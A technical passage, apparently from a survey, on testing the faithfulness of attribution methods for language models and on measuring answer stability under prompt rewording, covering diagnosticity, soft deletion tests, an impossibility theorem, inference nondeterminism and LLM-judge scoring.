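Leave-one-out has better comprehensiveness than the Shapley value for one word and worse for two. For sufficiency, it's the other way round. The deletion curve has values of 0.61, 0.37, 0.37 and 0.05 for leave-one-out, with an average of 0.35, and 0.61, 0.61, 0.08 and 0.05 for the Shapley value, with an average of 0.34. Reporting only the averages would slightly favor the Shapley value and hide the fact that the better method depends on the metric and the number of words.

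Attribution scores are also harder to test on long answers. Rezaee and colleagues adapted the two measures to generated sentences and tested them on Wikipedia biographies. Removing the top-ranked prompt sentences had a limited effect whichever method had ranked them, because a model can write a plausible biography from memory. When they compared the original and new biographies by cosine similarity, methods based on matching words did better, which they explained by the shared words themselves.

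### When the test resembles the method

A deletion test does nearly the same thing as leave-one-out, so it gives methods built on removal an advantage, as it did for MExGen against models' own rankings. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) likewise argue that Value Zeroing, which blanks a token's internal representation and measures the change, should in theory be the upper bound if the test measures the change in probability.

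This is a problem because removing a word can do more than take away its information. If blanking the word "Answer:" disrupts the model's output because the prompt no longer resembles its training data, Value Zeroing will give "Answer:" a high score and the deletion test will confirm it. The method and the test then agree because they make the same mistake. Zhao and Aletras (2023) argue in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* that a model is unlikely to process such damaged text in the way it processed the original.

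Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose a stricter definition of faithfulness with two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict the effect of a change before anyone makes it. If Δ is the observed change in the answer's score and Δ̂ the predicted one, then

$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$$

for some tolerance ξ. The second, validity, allows only changes that the model's training prepared it for. On this definition, a researcher who blanks words in a model that never saw blanked words can't claim that the resulting scores are faithful, however well they predict the effects.

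The two hints show that agreement also depends on which changes are tested. The Shapley values predict that the log-probability will fall by 1 when one hint is deleted and by 2 when both are. It actually stays the same when one is deleted and falls by 2 when both are. Leave-one-out predicts no change in either case, which is right only for the single deletion.

Madsen and colleagues work for Guide Labs, and their proposal suits the company's model, Steerling-8B. The model is trained to reconstruct random tokens that have been replaced with a mask token, so a masked prompt is familiar input. The validity condition seems right as a warning, but meeting it doesn't make masking neutral. A model trained to fill gaps may predict "professor" from "A Stanford [MASK] thinks", in which case the mask removes little information. For an ordinary chat model, deleting only "thinks" doesn't come close to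 meeting the condition, but deleting the professor's entire sentence probably does, because the remaining text is a normal question.

### Telling real scores from random ones

Researchers also need a way to choose between tests, because tests can disagree. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives an example in which four attribution methods explain why a classifier rated "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" as positive. The sufficiency test ranks word omission (leave-one-out) first and LIME last, but a test that counts how many top-ranked words must be removed before the classification changes ranks LIME first and word omission last.

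Chan and colleagues compare tests by their diagnosticity, the probability that a test *F* gives the better result to the more faithful of two explanations:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here *u* ≻ *v* means *u* is more faithful than *v*, and the subscript *F* means the test ranks them that way. Since nobody knows which of two real explanations is more faithful, the researchers paired each real explanation with random scores for the same text, assuming the real one is almost always better. They counted how often each test agreed, using 8,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and classifier. The table gives averages over three datasets.

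| Test | BERT | CNN (an older kind of network) |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Monotonicity (does the probability rise as more important words come back?) | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Correlation of scores with single-word deletions | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Fraction of words to remove before the verdict changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Does removing the top word change the verdict? | 8.1% | 10.5% |

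The last test does so badly because removing one word rarely changes the predicted label, so the real and random scores usually tie. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency came out best and need only five runs per explanation. Monotonicity and correlation need one run per word, an average of 193 on long film reviews.

Even so, comprehensiveness got about one pair in four wrong against random numbers. Telling two serious methods apart is presumably harder, and diagnosticity doesn't measure that. It also inherits the circularity, because the real explanations include word omission, whose scores come from the same kind of deletion as the test. (Causal diagnosticity, a later variant for written explanations, avoids random scores as the standard of comparison.)

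### Soft tests and how much text they keep

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency treat all the top words alike. If two methods both choose "like" and "movie" but disagree about which matters more, they get the same result. Zhao and Aletras therefore replaced all-or-nothing removal with a soft version that uses every score. If a word has a score *a* between 0 and 1, the sufficiency test keeps each number in its embedding with probability *a*, and the comprehensiveness test keeps each with probability 1 − *a*. Numbers that aren't kept become zero.

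On four datasets with BERT-type models, this raised average diagnosticity from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. All four values are far below those of Chan and colleagues, and three are below one half. Ties may partly explain this, because these versions of the tests count any rise in the answer's probability as zero, and a tie doesn't count as a win. The datasets and attribution methods also differ from those Chan and colleagues used.

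Huang and Chan found a flaw in a later version of the soft tests, which keeps or blanks whole words. The attribution scores determine how many words are kept, so a method with higher scores keeps more text in the sufficiency test and removes more in the comprehensiveness test. It can therefore do better on both tests without ranking the words better. With Llama 3.1 8B on film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, compared with 18 for integrated gradients and 8 for Value Zeroing. On soft sufficiency, where higher is better, random scores reached 0.132, integrated gradients 0.089, and Value Zeroing 0.032, the lowest of all.

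The correction makes every method keep the same expected share of the words, π. It raises all of a method's scores *s*ᵢ to a power α, chosen so that their average over the *m* words is π:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose method A scores four words 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, and method B scores them 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. B's scores are the square roots of A's, so both methods rank the words identically. But B keeps 1.8 words on average, while A keeps 1. After the correction, the two methods' scores are the same for any π. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

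The correction changed the rankings a lot. For soft sufficiency on the film reviews, random scores fell from second place to last with both Llama and Mistral 7B. Value Zeroing rose from last to first with one model and from last to second with the other.

The comprehensiveness results remained less convincing. Averaged over five datasets, random scores still beat attention, Value Zeroing and ReAGent on one model, and gradient times input on the other. Most methods beat random scores only when π was above about one half. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because the models need more context to do the task or because the methods rank their top words in the wrong order.

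### Grad-ELLM

Huang and Chan also introduce an attribution method of their own, Grad-ELLM. For each token in the prompt, it takes the value vector from an attention layer, multiplies it by the gradient of the answer's score with respect to that layer's output, and multiplies the result by an attention weight. In symbols, with *w* for the gradient, λ for the weight and *v* for the value vector,

$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Big)$$

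The method then combines these scores across several layers. Grad-ELLM computes the weight λ by rescaling the raw query–key similarities to run from 0 to 1, so many tokens get substantial scores, whereas the usual softmax weight tends to concentrate on a few. Grad-ELLM takes 0.32 seconds per film review on Llama, compared with 6.45 for integrated gradients and 45.2 for Value Zeroing.

Grad-ELLM had the best average corrected comprehensiveness with both models, but the evidence for it is weaker than this suggests. On one model, it scored 0.520, against 0.517 for DeepLIFT, another gradient-based method. On the other, it led DeepLIFT by 0.919 to 0.887, but that lead came from BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions where the measure reached values above 2. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM would have come fourth on that model, behind Value Zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT. Huang and Chan also chose the number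 of layers separately for each dataset and model, using the same measures they then used to compare the methods. No method clearly won on corrected sufficiency.

### Comparisons on open models

Huang and Chan also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests, using 2,000 texts from each of two film-review datasets as well as BoolQ. Their curves show how often the model's answer changed, so here a high deletion value and a low insertion value are good.

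| Method | Deletion, Llama | Deletion, Mistral | Insertion, Llama | Insertion, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Gradient times input | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Random scores | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

All the methods in the table beat random scores, but only narrowly on deletion, where removing words in random order already changed the answer 23 or 24% of the time. Plain attention did better than its reputation suggests, as it did in Jantsch and colleagues' comparison. Grad-ELLM did worse on insertion than every other method except random scores. Huang and Chan explain that many of its scores are similar, which makes the exact ranking of the words sensitive to noise.

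*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) offers much thinner evidence. It compares six methods on six models, none with more than 1.7 billion parameters, using seven prompts, including "What year did Albert Einstein visit Mars?" The paper's own method compares the probability of the response given the full prompt with its average probability when a word is replaced by each possible token, weighted by the probability the model assigns to that token. This is a principled way to fill the gap left by the word, but it requires a great deal of computation.

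Shilpika and colleagues report that their method was better than the others or close to them in most cases, but this means little because they used only seven prompts. If two methods were equally good, one or the other would still score higher on at least six of the seven about one time in eight. Their deletion test also replaces tokens instead of blanking them, which resembles what their method does. Walker and Ewetz used 500 examples for their deletion tests on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, so the small gains they found for CAGE are better supported.

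### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that some attribution scores can't answer certain questions reliably. Computing the scores more accurately or testing more prompts would not fix this. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from a baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

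The questions are about local behaviour: if one feature changes a little and the others stay the same, does the output rise, fall or stay put? The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary within some range around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to contain functions with any given behaviour inside the neighbourhood and simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.

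A small example illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose a model has one feature, whose current value is 1 and whose baseline is 0. Model A is *f*(*x*) = *x*. Model B rises from 0 to 1.5 as *x* goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls, passing through 1 at *x* = 1. Both have *f*(1) − *f*(0) = 1, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But a slight increase in the feature raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any score, there is a model that has both.

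Suppose someone uses the score to decide whether the output is sensitive to a feature. Let sensitivity be the probability of detecting this when it is true, and specificity the probability of ruling it out when it is false, each for the worst-case model. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip gets 0.5 for each and meets this limit exactly, so no rule based on the attribution scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

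People do draw such conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who, in a study of clinical trials, took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. The theorem shows that this doesn't follow in general.

A worst case may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on eight standard datasets of tables and images. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing when used to tell which way to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. Simpler local methods, such as gradients and LIME, could do better on the tables, but every method was close to chance on images.

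For small enough changes, the plain gradient answers the question about sensitivity. In the earlier ReLU example, gradient times input gives 0, which is the right answer for someone asking what a small change would do. Integrated gradients gives 1, which describes the difference between the current input and a distant baseline.

The theorem doesn't transfer directly to leave-one-out or Shapley values over words, because a word that is either present or absent can't change by a small amount. Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to discrete features with more than a few values, which might cover a word with many possible replacements. It applies more directly to integrated gradients, which treat embeddings as continuous. Whether or not the theorem applies, the redundant hints show a similar gap for words.

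A user can instead decide exactly what they want to know and test it by running the model. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that, for a concrete question, repeated runs can beat more complex attribution methods. To see whether the professor's sentence changed the answer, the user can delete it and rerun the model. To see whether the answer depends on how the sentence is worded, they can try twenty rewordings. This takes 21 runs, including one with the original wording, and no attribution scores.

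## Measuring how stable answers are under small input changes

Suppose a user tries 20 rewordings of the professor's sentence, and the model answers B to 17 of them and A to 3. The answer may depend on the wording, but anyone measuring stability has to rule out two other explanations. The three rewordings may have changed the meaning of the sentence, or the model may sometimes answer A even when the prompt stays the same.

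### Which changes should move the answer

Some changes to a prompt should leave the answer alone, and others should move it.

| Change | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Format | "A)" becomes "(1)" | Same option |
| Paraphrase | "5 mg" becomes "five mg" | Same answer |
| Typing error | "diabetes" becomes "diabetees" | Same answer |
| Option order | Mississippian moves from A to C | Same option, new letter |
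| Fact or number | John gives away 3 of his 5 apples, not 2 | Answer moves from 3 to 2 |

The two medical examples come from *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026). When the order of the options changes, the researcher has to compare the text of the chosen options, not their letters. If the reordering puts a different option under A, a model that answers A both times has given two different answers.

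The right category depends on the question. A typo matters if the prompt asks how many letters a word has, and a patient's sex matters for some diagnoses but not for others.

### Writing paraphrases and checking them

In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote twelve prompt templates per task by hand, in four styles, including one that assigns the model a role and one that adds an emotional appeal. Language models can produce paraphrases faster. In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) used 30 versions of each task description. A model wrote most of them and could change the length or add unnecessary words as long as the meaning stayed the same.

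Models told to paraphrase a question don't always keep its numbers the same. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) includes an audit of 400 generated paraphrases, 13 of which had different numbers from the original. One paraphrase replaced "five pen pals and stopped writing to two" with "the remaining 3", which left the model under test with less arithmetic to do. For 138 of the 200 questions, the generator produced the same rewording twice, so those questions had only one paraphrase to test.

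A common way to check a paraphrase is to compare its embedding with that of the original. This catches paraphrases that change the topic, but it can miss an added or dropped "not", as with the drug that is or isn't safe for children. Alkaeed's procedure replaces medical terms with their nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, and one of the examples changes "auscultation" (listening to the chest) to "stethoscope". Zhuo and colleagues also had people rate how similar the rewritten prompts were to the originals, and corrected the rewrites by hand.

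Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, make the checking easier by rewording only the instruction. Their benchmark tests LLM judges. In one pair, the first instruction asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and the second asks whether it is "accurate". The statement stays the same, so the 880 items need only 40 pairs of instructions, few enough for a person to read. Software checks that both instructions in a pair allow the same answers and that one doesn't ask the opposite of the other. An earlier version of the benchmark contained a template that reversed the question, which made every judge look less stable than it was. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that the software can't establish that "factually correct" and "accurate" mean the same thing to a model.

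### Why the accuracy spread is not enough

The simplest measure is the accuracy spread, the gap between the best and the worst wording. If *A*ₗ is the model's accuracy under wording *l*, then

$$\text{spread} = \max_l A_l - \min_l A_l$$

Some researchers report the standard deviation of the accuracies instead. Both can hide a lot of instability. Suppose a model answers ten questions under two wordings:

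| Questions | Wording 1 | Wording 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | right | right |
| 7 and 8 | wrong | right |
| 9 and 10 | right | wrong |

The model scores 8 out of 10 with each wording, so the spread is 0. But it answers only six questions correctly with both wordings, and whether it answers the other four correctly depends on the wording.

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, relates the two views. Let *s*ⱼₗ be 1 if the model gets question *j* right under wording *l* and 0 otherwise. For *m* questions,

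$$\max_l \frac{1}{m}\sum_j s_{jl} - \min_l \frac{1}{m}\sum_j s_{jl} \;\le\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \left(\max_l s_{jl} - \min_l s_{jl}\right)$$

The left side is the spread, and the right side is the average gap per question. In the example, they are 0 and 0.4. They are equal only if one wording is best for every question and one wording is worst for every question.

### Measures that compare answers question by question

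Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. With *k* wordings and *y*ⱼₐ for the answer to question *j* under wording *a*,

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{1}{\binom{k}{2}} \sum_{a<b} \mathbf{1}[y_{ja} = y_{jb}]$$

where the bold **1** equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. For the ten questions, agreement is 0.6. The measure needs no answer key, but it flatters a model that nearly always gives the same answer. If a model says YES 90% of the time under each wording, two unrelated sets of its answers would agree 82% of the time by chance. Cohen's κ corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most there could be. An observed agreement of 0.90 then becomes (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

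Zhuo and colleagues' PromptSensiScore compares correctness instead of answers:

$$\text{PSS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{1}{\binom{k}{2}} \sum_{a<b} |s_{ja} - s_{jb}|$$

The measure also works with quality scores between 0 and 1. For right-or-wrong answers, it is the probability that two randomly chosen wordings differ in correctness, which is 0.4 for the ten questions. Zhuo and colleagues generally regard a model as robust if the measure is below 0.1. With twelve wordings, its maximum is 0.55, reached when six answers are right and six are wrong, because 36 of the 66 pairs then differ.

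Measures based on correctness miss changes from one wrong answer to another. They also count a question as stable if the model gets it wrong under every wording, so adding ten such questions to the ten in the example would halve the PromptSensiScore to 0.2. Sadrieh therefore also reports the variation for only questions that the model gets right under at least one wording.

Errica and colleagues propose two separate measures for tasks where the model sorts texts into *C* classes. They first average the model's predictions for a text *x* over *Q* rewordings ρ of the prompt:

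$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q} p(y \mid x, \rho_i)$$

Their sensitivity is the entropy of this average, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{y} \bar{p}(y \mid x)\,\ln \bar{p}(y \mid x)$$

Suppose a model sorts questions into four classes by what they ask for. The sensitivity is 0.44 for a question it labels "person" in seven of ten rewordings and "description" in the other three, and 0 for a question it labels "person" every time.

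Their consistency compares two different texts, *x* and *x*′, that belong to the same class:

$$C(x, x') = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y} |\bar{p}(y \mid x) - \bar{p}(y \mid x')|$$

Consistency is 0.7 for the two questions about people. Unlike output consistency in the usual sense, this measure doesn't compare answers to versions of one input. When sensitivity and consistency are both high, the rewordings cause the same mistakes throughout a class, which suggests that a better prompt would help. When consistency is low, the problem may be in the model.

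POSIX, an index from Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, uses log-probabilities. The model writes a response *y*ⱼ to each of *N* wordings *x*ⱼ, and the index measures how much the probability of each response changes under the other wordings:

$$\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\frac{\bigl|\log P(y_j \mid x_i) - \log P(y_j \mid x_j)\bigr|}{L_j}$$

Here *L*ⱼ is the number of tokens in the response. If the model answers B with probability 0.9 under one wording and 0.6 under another, agreement is perfect but ψ is ln(0.9/0.6) = 0.41. So POSIX detects shifts in probability that don't change the answer. It also rises when the responses are more varied or differ more in meaning, and readers can't tell from the score alone which of these happened. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that it can also rise when two responses express the same meaning in different words.

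### The noise floor

All these measures can report instability when the wording has no effect. Suppose a model answers B with probability 0.7 and C with probability 0.3. Two runs on the same prompt agree if both give B or both give C, which happens with probability

$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

Answers to two wordings of this question can agree only 58% of the time even if rewording changed nothing. Errica and colleagues' sensitivity score has the same problem when the predictions are probabilities. A model with a 70/30 split under every rewording scores 0.44, the same as the model that changed its label in three cases out of ten. Errica and colleagues avoid this by setting the temperature to zero, which puts nearly all the probability on one label in each prediction.

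A lower temperature reduces the noise. Answer tokens with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1 have probabilities of 0.84 and 0.16 at temperature 0.5, and agreement between repeated runs rises to 74%. At temperature zero, the model should always answer B, but the experiment then measures only whether the most probable answer changes. A rewording that lowers B's probability from 0.95 to 0.55 has no visible effect, while one that lowers it from 0.51 to 0.49 flips the answer every time. If users will run the model at temperature 1, the results at zero may not describe what they will see.

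### Why temperature zero can still vary

A model can give different outputs to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

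The same prompt can produce slightly different numbers at different times of day because the software divides up the sums differently depending on how many requests the server processes together. This number, the batch size, depends on how busy the server is. Many engineers attribute the variation to parallel processors, which may finish their work in a different order each time. But when the company repeated the same matrix multiplication a thousand times, the results were identical to the last bit.

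A tiny rounding difference matters only if two tokens are almost equally probable. It can then change which token ranks first, and all the later text builds on that token. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the problem is especially pronounced in reasoning models, where early rounding differences can lead to different chains of thought. The number and type of processors also affect the output.

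Software can fix the order of the additions regardless of batch size, but this slows inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its version, compared with 61.5% in Thinking Machines Lab's post. LMSYS's software also accepts a fixed random seed, which makes repeated runs identical even at higher temperatures. However, the answer is still one random draw, and the identical repeats don't show how much it could vary with other seeds.

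### Separating the effect of wording from noise

To find out how much of the variation comes from the wording, a researcher can use repeated runs:

1. Run each question at least twice under wording 1 and twice under wording 2, with the same settings.
2. Compute the repeat agreement, between runs of the same wording, and average it over the two wordings.
3. Compute the cross agreement, between runs of different wordings.
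4. Subtract the repeat agreement from the cross agreement. A clearly negative result means that rewording costs more agreement than running the same prompt again.
5. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole questions, because several runs on one question are not independent evidence.

Bellibatlu and colleagues use this design. Repeating only one of the wordings can hide the effect of rewording. Suppose a model answers B with probability 0.7 under wording 1 and 0.9 under wording 2, and otherwise answers C. Cross agreement is 0.66 and wording 1's repeat agreement is 0.58, so a researcher who repeated only wording 1 would find no drop in agreement from rewording. Wording 2's repeat agreement is 0.82, so the average of the two is 0.70, and cross agreement is 0.04 below that average.

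The subtraction is less informative when the model is very noisy. If B has probability 0.6 under one wording and 0.4 under the other, the preferred answer has flipped, but repeat agreement is 0.52 and cross agreement is 0.48, so the difference is again only −0.04. In a pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues, a wrong setting lowered repeat agreement to 0.864, which hid the entire effect of rewording. They now draw no conclusions where repeat agreement is below 0.90. This rule can bias the results because it selects cases by one of the two numbers in the subtraction, so they also report the results without it.

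For numerical outputs, stability can be measured by standard deviation instead of agreement. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that score a robot's progress from images. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 across ten calls with identical inputs, compared with 0.52 across paraphrases, so noise explains little of the variation between paraphrases.

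Paraphrases can serve as the baseline for measuring the effect of a change in content. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, which changed 14.9% of the answers. Paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1%, so the 14.9% figure alone is not evidence of gender bias. They made sure that both kinds of edit changed a similar share of tokens, since larger edits will probably have larger effects. They also recommend comparing the probabilities of the options instead of only counting changed answers.

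Gender may have an effect of its own even if swapping it changes answers only as often as paraphrasing does. Paraphrases may shift answers in different directions while the gender swap always shifts them the same way, so Yang and colleagues test the direction separately. A study of the professor's sentence could use their other baseline, which adds an irrelevant sentence to the start of the prompt.

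### Comparing free text by meaning

Two free-text answers rarely have identical wording, so researchers have to decide whether they mean the same thing. One method uses an entailment classifier and puts two answers in the same cluster if each follows from the other. Agreement is the share of answer pairs in the same cluster. This method separates "born in Houston" from "born and raised in Houston", which may be too strict if the question was only where she was born. Clusters can also depend on the order in which answers are compared. If the classifier labels "about 100" and "about 105" as equivalent, and also "about 105" and "about 110", but not "about 100" and "about 110", there is no correct way to group the three.

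The other method is to ask an LLM judge. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring creates much of the instability that researchers attribute to models. Across twelve templates on a set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy was 0.28 under the older scoring method and 0.005 with a judge. But the switch changed the task as well as the grading, because the older method compared the log-probabilities of the options, while the judge graded answers that the model had written.

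Hua and colleagues also had people grade 600 answers from each of six datasets, and these grades closely matched the judge's. For 73% of the questions, all twelve templates led to the same grade, so for about one question in four, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. Hua and colleagues nevertheless take the 73% as evidence that templates have minimal impact. Average accuracy can be stable even when individual grades change, because gains on some questions can offset losses on others, as in the example with ten questions, where the spread was 0.

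A judge introduces its own errors. If it wrongly marks 5% of equivalent answer pairs as different, a perfectly stable model will appear to agree with itself only 95% of the time. Using the same judge for the repeated runs partly corrects for this, because its mistakes lower both kinds of agreement. The wording of the judge's instructions can also change its verdict. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' tests, rewording the instructions lowered agreement by about 18 points when judges rated coherence from 1 to 5, and by about 6 points when they gave yes-or-no verdicts on facts. A judge that compares two answers should therefore probably give a yes-or-no verdict.

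### Stable answers can be wrong

A model that gives the same wrong answer under every wording has perfect agreement. In the earlier version of Bellibatlu and colleagues' benchmark, the better candidate always came first, so a judge that always answered "A" would have looked perfectly stable and perfectly accurate. The current version presents each pair of candidates in both orders.

An irrelevant cue can also produce stable answers. If the model follows the professor under all twenty rewordings, it answers B every time, and the researcher cannot tell from that agreement that the professor is the reason. To find out, the researcher has to delete the professor's sentence or change it to favour A.

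Stability tests should also include edits that change the correct answer. A model that always answers "3" is stable on every paraphrase of the question about John's apples, and its error shows up only in a version where he gives away three of them.

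## How unstable models are, and why

Early studies of prompt wording found that trivial changes could greatly alter a model's score. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues introduced FormatSpread, which changes only a prompt's formatting, such as its separators, capital letters and spaces, and measures the resulting spread in accuracy. According to Sadrieh's review, they found gaps of up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning. The largest gap came from Llama 2 13B, a model released that year. Mizrahi and colleagues paraphrased the instructions instead. They evaluated more than 6.5 million instances across 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that a paraphrase could change which model scored higher. Cao and colleagues reported in 2024 that the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, also from 2023, were 45.48 points apart, with the worst scoring only 9.38%. This model was no more stable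 than the 7-billion-parameter version. The standard deviation across prompts was 0.156 for the larger model and 0.133 for the smaller one.

These models are about three years old, and the best-known figures are extremes. The gap between the best and worst prompt also grows as researchers try more prompts, so the results from two ordinary wordings would usually differ by much less.

### When the scoring is at fault

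In September 2025, Hua and colleagues argued that much of this instability came from the way researchers scored the answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. Four of the models were open, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

For multiple-choice questions, the older scoring method records the most probable option without checking the response the model generates. This can record the wrong answer when a template asks for a full sentence. One of the twelve templates tells the model to reply "I have chosen option", followed by its choice. Suppose a model follows this instruction on the temple-mound question and gives "I" a probability of 0.98 as the first token, with 0.004 for "B" and 0.003 for "A". If the scoring compares the letters at that position, it records B, even though the model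 would have gone on to write "I have chosen option A". With a template that ends in "Answer:", the same model might put 0.9 on "A", so the recorded answer would change from B to A even though the model chose A both times.

Scoring free-text answers has a similar problem. On questions about stories, the older method counts the words an answer shares with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" gets half marks when the reference is "50 years".

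An LLM judge avoids both problems because it reads the response and decides whether it matches the reference answer. Hua and colleagues measured how similar the models' rankings were across templates, using a correlation that is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the average correlation was 0.30 with the older scoring and 0.92 with the judge. Under the older scoring, changing the option labels from "A:" to "(1)" completely reversed the ranking.

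Good rules can work as well as a judge. On mathematics problems, where the software recognised equivalent expressions, the correlation was 0.96 either way.

Scoring probably inflated some of the early findings too. In Hua and colleagues' tests, the standard deviation of Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy fell from 0.141 to 0.018 when a judge replaced rigid answer matching. Rigid matching is unlikely to explain the 45-point gap on Cao and colleagues' benchmark, however. Alkaeed identifies that benchmark as RobustAlpacaEval, which builds on AlpacaEval, where a language model grades free-form responses.

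### What a judge leaves, and what it can hide

A judge removes the instability that comes from misreading an answer. It can't remove cases where the answer itself changes. Hua and colleagues' human grades make it possible to estimate how common these are. They report Fleiss' κ, which corrects for chance like Cohen's κ but treats the twelve templates as twelve raters:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D}{D_e}$$

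Here *D* is the share of template pairs that lead to different grades on the same question, which is the same quantity as the PromptSensiScore. *D*ₑ is the share expected by chance, which is at most 0.5 when answers are either right or wrong. For all six datasets combined, κ was 0.81, so *D* is at most about 0.09. This means two random templates led to different grades on fewer than one question in ten.

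The result is less reassuring for difficult questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, only 52% of the questions got the same grade under all twelve templates, compared with 86% on ARC-Challenge. This and a κ of 0.67 imply that two randomly chosen templates led to different grades on roughly 8 to 16% of the GPQA questions. The rankings also improved less, with the correlation for the same four open models rising from 0.15 to only 0.50. Hua and colleagues' main figure for GPQA is 0.90, but it includes the three commercial models, which probably rank above the others whatever the template.

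A lenient judge could also make a model look steadier than it is. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60% under one template and 80% under another, and the judge accepts half of the wrong answers. The measured accuracies would be 80% and 90%, so the spread would fall from 20 points to 10.

The human check makes this unlikely for most of the datasets, since the judge's agreement with people, corrected for chance, was 0.92 overall. It was only 0.67 on the questions about stories, but people's agreement with one another on those questions was 0.69. The choice of judge can also affect the results. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 0.005 when GPT-4o mini graded its answers and 0.020 when Gemini graded its own.

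The judge was also told to ignore explanations and consider only the final answer. If a rewording makes a medical chatbot drop a warning but keep its diagnosis, this kind of judge won't detect the change. Hua and colleagues make a good case that average accuracy and rankings are steadier than earlier work suggested, but on hard questions like those in GPQA, whether an answer is correct can still depend on the prompt template.

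### Measurements from 2026

Alkaeed's study of medical questions found that rewording or restructuring prompts lowered scores by only about 2 to 8 points across all the models and measures. It tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3, BioLlama3, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT, all old by current standards, on 100 exam questions. For GPT-3.5, the share of valid responses fell from 99.2% to 96.1% with reworded prompts and to 94.2% with restructured ones. In one example, restructuring the prompt changed the diagnosis from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to fluid in the lungs. Alkaeed writes that models often break down under such changes, an alarming conclusion to draw from rather mild results.

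With 100 questions, that last drop is about five responses. The study's summary treats the share of valid responses as accuracy, although a valid response can still be wrong. It reports no comparison with repeated runs of the same prompt, so some of the drop could be noise. The individual example still matters because even a rare change in diagnosis can harm a patient.

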